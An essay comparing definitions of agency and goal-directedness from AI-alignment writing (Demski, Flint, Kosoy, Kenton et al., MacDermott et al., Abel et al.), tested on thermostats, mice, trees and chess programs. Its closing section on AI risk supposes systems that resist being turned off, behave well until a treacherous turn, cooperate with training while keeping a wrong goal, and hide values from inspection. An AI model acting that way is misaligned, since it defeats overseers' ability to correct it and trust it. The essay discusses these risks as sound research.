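In *Selection vs Control*, Demski lists five things that range from plainly inanimate to clearly agent-like. A bottle cap may do its job very well, but it has no sensors and can't act. A thermostat has a sensor, a heater and a rule for correcting errors. Similar devices might link many sensors to many actions in ways so complex that no single part represents the target. Demski thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this sort, and considers them relatively agentic because they achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings. A guided missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski assumes it calculates its course by formula, though he isn't sure that real missiles do. The last example is a chess program, which searches through many possible continuations to play well in one actual game.

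Only the chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Demski agrees that it is clearly agent-like, but he thinks things become agent-like "somewhere before this stage", though he doesn't say where. He suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostat-like systems a high one, even if they never search.

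His list, however, combines more than one scale. A plant copes with far more kinds of problems than a missile, but the missile has a model of where its target is. Two people could agree that agency begins earlier on the list than the chess program and still disagree about whether the plant or the missile has more of it.

*The ground of optimization* also treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. In Flint's examples, a network that identifies faces uses AI but doesn't optimize in his sense. A tree does, though he doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent, while a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place qualifies as both. Kosoy complained in her review that Flint never explains what the robot has that the tree lacks.

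### Optimization plus learning

Kosoy sees agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any world in a certain class towards an outcome, without knowing in advance which of those worlds it is in. She finds the same idea in reinforcement learning theory and in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which scores an agent on how well it does across many environments.

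The heated room shows how this differs from requiring search. Suppose the outdoor temperature is either 0 or 10 degrees and the window is either open or closed, which makes four possible worlds. The thermostat with the integral term doesn't search, but it brings the room to 20 degrees in all four. The program that searches by scoring six heater settings does so only in the two where the window is closed.

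It is less clear whether the thermostat learns anything. Its running total settles at whatever value supplies the heat the room needs, and the designer didn't have to know that value. If this counts as learning, the thermostat learns only a single number. It can't learn that its heater works backwards, for example, because its rule has no place to store that fact. Learning therefore seems to come in degrees, and Kosoy's formula doesn't specify how much an agent needs.

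An ordinary chess program is also a hard case for her view. It searches a great deal, but its programmers gave it the rules, and it may play its thousandth game the same way as its first. But it beats many opponents it has never met. Whether that makes it an agent depends on whether a new opponent counts as a new environment.

### Both a searcher and a controller

In the comments on his later post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski explains that he used to define an agent more strictly, as "both a searcher and a controller", meaning something that uses an internal search to carry out a control task in the outside world. A chess program qualifies, but a linear program solver only searches and a thermostat only controls.

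He thought the definition might be too restrictive. Another participant liked it anyway, and said that people control things by searching repeatedly, whereas evolution searches by repeatedly acting on the world. This participant didn't consider evolution an agent, partly because it is so spread out that it has no clear boundary.

The same participant then raised a difficulty. Someone who writes a poem one line at a time, guided by intuition, produces a very specific result without searching through possible poems. A chain of reasoning may also reach a precise conclusion with hardly any branching. If these don't involve search, the definition excludes people during some of their most deliberate activities.

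### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency without mentioning search. It counts something as an agent if it would switch to another policy when its actions came to have different consequences. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

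Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing left then gives the better chance, 0.7, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will choose left. This change of policy is what marks the mouse as an agent.

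A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenters make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to the changes, Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals.

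A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but its policy stays the same. To test whether the policy would adapt, Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. Suppose this happens in the heated room when it is 0 degrees outside and 18 inside. At first the proportional thermostat still calls for 1.8 degrees per hour, which now cools the room, while the room loses another 1.8 through its walls. The thermostat increases the cooling as the room gets colder, and after an hour the room is at about 12.5 degrees. Its policy does not adapt, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent.

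The designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally isn't one if nothing updates it after training. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

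This is true of thermostats, but the test is too easy to pass when applied to the enlarged system. A bottle cap considered together with its manufacturer would also pass, since the manufacturer would make wider caps for wider bottles. We would learn about the manufacturer from that result, but very little about the cap.

When the test is applied to a device alone, Ashby's homeostat seems to pass. When Ashby reversed one of its connections, it changed its own settings until the magnets returned to the centre. An ordinary chess program fails, because if rooks began to move diagonally, it would keep planning with the old rules until someone edited them. A program that takes the rules of the game as an input would pass. A device is an agent in this sense if information about the effects of its actions can reach the part that sets its policy, and searching alone does not ensure that.

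### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function and work out what a system would do if it were pursuing it with a given level of competence. At each level, they use the most random behaviour that achieves that much utility, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to

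exp(β × expected utility of the action)

If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and the larger β is, the more often the system picks the best one. The score uses the β that best predicts the system's real behaviour. It is the average log probability that this prediction gives to the system's actual actions, minus the same average for a random guess.

For example, suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Predicting each direction with a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

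An on/off thermostat makes the same kind of choice. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the utility function rewards moving the temperature towards 20. A thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. If its switch jams in the "on" position, it is right only half the time and scores zero. Cutting the wire to the heater also brings the score to zero, even though the thermostat still works, because a system can't be goal-directed in this sense towards something it doesn't affect. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it is always wrong, scores 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, and they note that the score could be given a negative sign instead.

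Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. When the researchers enlarged the goal to two, three and then four squares, the best policy's score for goal-directedness fell each time, because more policies would have done well. By the same reasoning, a thermostat's success in keeping a room comfortable is little evidence of a goal when the weather is so mild that almost any heater setting would work.

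The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. The jammed thermostat scores zero for the goal of 20 degrees but 0.69 for the goal of making the room hotter. If the goal can be about a system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Two nearly identical policies can also score very differently if a different first move leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from ones that fit a system's behavior only in familiar conditions, and that understanding a network's internal algorithm might work better.

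### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start with four conditions for agency. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

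One can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places, such as around the sensor and switch or around the heater as well. Which parts count as the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. Some utility function fits any behaviour, even the constant output of a broken thermostat, so one needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. A thermostat's fixed rule can be called adaptive because its output changes with the temperature, or non-adaptive because it always gives the same output for the same reading.

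*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in the highest.

The objection goes too far. An object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, the speed is an objective fact. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet defined frames mathematically. Their argument shows that a verdict requires choices, but their further claim that these choices are arbitrary doesn't follow, since some frames may predict a system's behaviour much better than others. They themselves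 suggest predictive power as one way to choose a frame.

The other two proposals also need such choices. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the real goal, their method may label something that leads to that goal as the goal.

### Verdicts on four systems

The table applies the main definitions to the thermostat, a tree, a guided missile that steers by formula, and a chess program with fixed code. Flint discusses the tree, and Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, but many of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

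| What the definition requires | Thermostat | Tree | Missile | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: internal search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Optimizing system: reliable convergence | Yes, with its room | Yes, with its surroundings | Yes, with its target | Yes, against weaker opponents |
| Agent: search and control | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent: optimization and learning | At most one number | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
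| Agent: a different policy if actions had different effects | Only with its designers | Mainly through evolution | Only with its designers | Only with its designers |
| Goal-directed: a goal predicts behaviour | Well, for a set temperature | Well, for growing towards light | Well, for hitting the target | Well, for winning |

The missile's results are similar to the thermostat's in every row. Its model of the world, which sets it apart in Demski's list, makes little difference because none of these definitions requires one. The chess program stands out only where the definition requires search. The last row can't be used to rank the four systems because the highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each.

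Other criteria would group the systems differently. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, base goals on the way an autonomous system maintains itself, and also require that it compensate for disturbances or switch strategies. A tree maintains itself, but a thermostat does not, and a missile destroys itself when it hits its target.

### What is at stake for AI

The definitions matter in AI safety because researchers worry about *misaligned* systems, which pursue something other than what people wanted. In a comment on Flint's essay, Rohin Shah restated the worry without mentioning search. He defines a task as an environment together with a target. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. For example, a thermostat with its heater solves the task of keeping a room at 20 degrees. An object performs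 better if it reaches the target faster and withstands more disturbances, and it is more general if it can solve more tasks and a wider variety of them.

Shah argues that as AI systems become more general, people will use them for more economically valuable tasks, and the systems will withstand more disturbances, possibly including attempts to turn them off. We could then end up with a system that robustly drives the world towards a target nobody wanted. Flint similarly describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth moving outside its own basin of attraction.

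Shah thinks it is an advantage that this argument doesn't depend on a search or a stored objective, but he acknowledges a drawback. Some safety research aims at AI that *tries* to do what its operator wants, and a framework that describes only outcomes can't express trying. Such a framework also has trouble accounting for abilities that a system never uses. Shah points out that he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so nobody could tell from his behaviour alone that he is able to.

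Kosoy objects that a broad notion of "optimization risk" groups AI with dangers that need very different solutions. It would include pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection, as well as runaway global warming and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical disaster in which a bubble of altered space expands and destroys whatever it reaches. She thinks agency can arise in an AI without anyone designing it and is hard to avoid in a sufficiently powerful system, so researchers should study agency and learning directly.

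Her objection is strong against using Flint's definition alone to identify dangerous systems. It is weaker against Shah's version, which also relies on generality. A pathogen may resist many attempts to stop it, but it can't take on a wide range of other tasks. Flint replied to Shah that the object should also solve each task in a reasonably broad range of environments. With that addition, Shah's account comes close to Kosoy's requirement that an agent succeed in worlds it didn't know in advance.

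Demski worries that people who focus only on systems that search might overlook other risks. In 2019, he argued that a controller without search could steer powerfully towards the wrong thing and be severely misaligned. He didn't expect it to carry out an explicitly planned *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it sees an opportunity to do otherwise, but he said nobody understood such systems well enough to be confident about this.

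Demski's later post is less reassuring. He argues that equally effective systems are equally concerning, whatever algorithm they run. He also doubts that search can be clearly separated from other methods, because methods range from trying every option, to searching with rules of thumb, to solving a problem directly with calculus, to looking up a stored answer. A system that works by something like calculus never goes through a list of plans, but it can still keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to decide what to do. Demski considers this separation critical to deception. Training could then improve the system's knowledge of the world while leaving its goal wrong, and the system could cooperate with the training for its own purposes.

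Richard Ngo objected that Demski's category of worrying controllers included any highly competent policy. Demski replied by excluding completely short-sighted systems, though he hadn't yet defined what he meant by short-sighted. A program that aims only to answer each question well, regardless of what happens afterwards, may give bad answers, but it isn't systematically steering the world toward any particular outcome.

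It is also unclear why training would produce a controller that is good at pursuing a goal nobody trained it for. Demski answers that training tends to find compact strategies rather than tables of separate answers, and that a compact strategy can carry over to new situations in the wrong way. He thinks the explicit goal may matter more than the search. There is little reason to expect a system's separate bad habits to lead to the same outcome, but a single wrong goal would make them do so.

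One reader disagreed that a system needs an explicit goal to pursue the wrong goal consistently. A value could be spread across many interlocking rules of thumb that together have nearly the same effect as an explicit goal, as happens with people who act on values they don't want others to see. An inspection of such a system for a search procedure or a stored objective would find neither.
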